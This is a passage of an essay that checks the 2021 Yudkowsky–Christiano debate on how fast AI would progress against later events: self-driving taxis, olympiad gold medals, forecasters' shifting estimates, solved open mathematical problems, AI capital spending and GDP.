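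Yudkowsky said it would not surprise him "in the least" if the world ended before self-driving cars went on sale to the mass market. He gave more than 50% probability to scenarios in which an AGI company could build a prototype driver, but its technology became capable of destroying the world before regulators allowed mass-market sales. He also described scenarios in which more limited AI made self-driving possible well before that.

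Waymo's driverless taxis, which carry paying passengers in several American cities, look more like the second kind of scenario. They have not settled the claim, because Yudkowsky was talking about sales. On 14 September he told Christiano that ten years would be enough for many countries to approve self-driving cars, so he was not predicting that regulators would hold them back indefinitely. Christiano thought the cars would very likely be in wide use before AI could end the world. Their wide use would count against Yudkowsky's favoured scenarios, but he had not ruled it out. He had said only that the world ending first would not surprise him.

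### Whether progress has looked gradual or fast

Assessments of the olympiad result divided much as the original debate had. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) treats the gold medals as incremental progress. Five of that year's problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was one of only three since 2000 that an American olympiad coach had rated "brutal". The contest therefore had almost no problems of the right difficulty to reveal a new ability. Epoch AI was impressed by the models' reliability, since they had one submission each and left no logical gaps in five proofs.

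Mowshowitz grew more alarmed as he thought about the details. Prediction markets had considered olympiad gold unlikely that year, and OpenAI had apparently reached it with general methods that might work elsewhere. But he also quoted a mathematician who thought the result had arrived on time. METR had been plotting the length of the tasks AI agents could complete, measured by how long they take a person. An olympiad problem takes a contestant about an hour and a half, so the result fit the existing trend.

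Progress can be smooth and still surprise almost everyone. Between July 2021 and July 2024, the forecasters' median date for gold moved from 2043 to 2029, then 2028, then 2026. If their estimates had been unbiased, some of the revisions should have moved the date later. There was apparently a steady trend that most people did not believe.

Christiano said in September 2021 that AI would probably move slowly through the human range on many tasks. According to a researcher at OpenAI, its models went from 12% on a preliminary American competition to olympiad gold in about 15 months. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed 16 months later. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a full year was four. Christiano gave no number for "slowly",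 but mathematics is a strong example against him. It is weaker evidence against gradual progress in general, because he had excluded theorem proving from the crowded fields where he expected smooth improvement.

AI spending looks closer to what Christiano expected. In 2021 he put annual spending at perhaps $10 billion on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research, and expected the total to reach trillions. Yudkowsky replied that trillions in investment and revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). AI has clearly not remained a neglected field with a few odd prototypes, although capital spending is not the same as research spending and these companies also build data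 centres for other purposes.

The wider economy has not yet boomed. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. Yudkowsky expected no boom before the end of the world, but Christiano's view also allows ordinary growth in 2026, before a boom begins. Christiano suggested a bet on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, and proposed that Yudkowsky would win once the end looked too close for those four years to happen first. One sign of this would be growth jumping from less than 10% one year to 50% the next.
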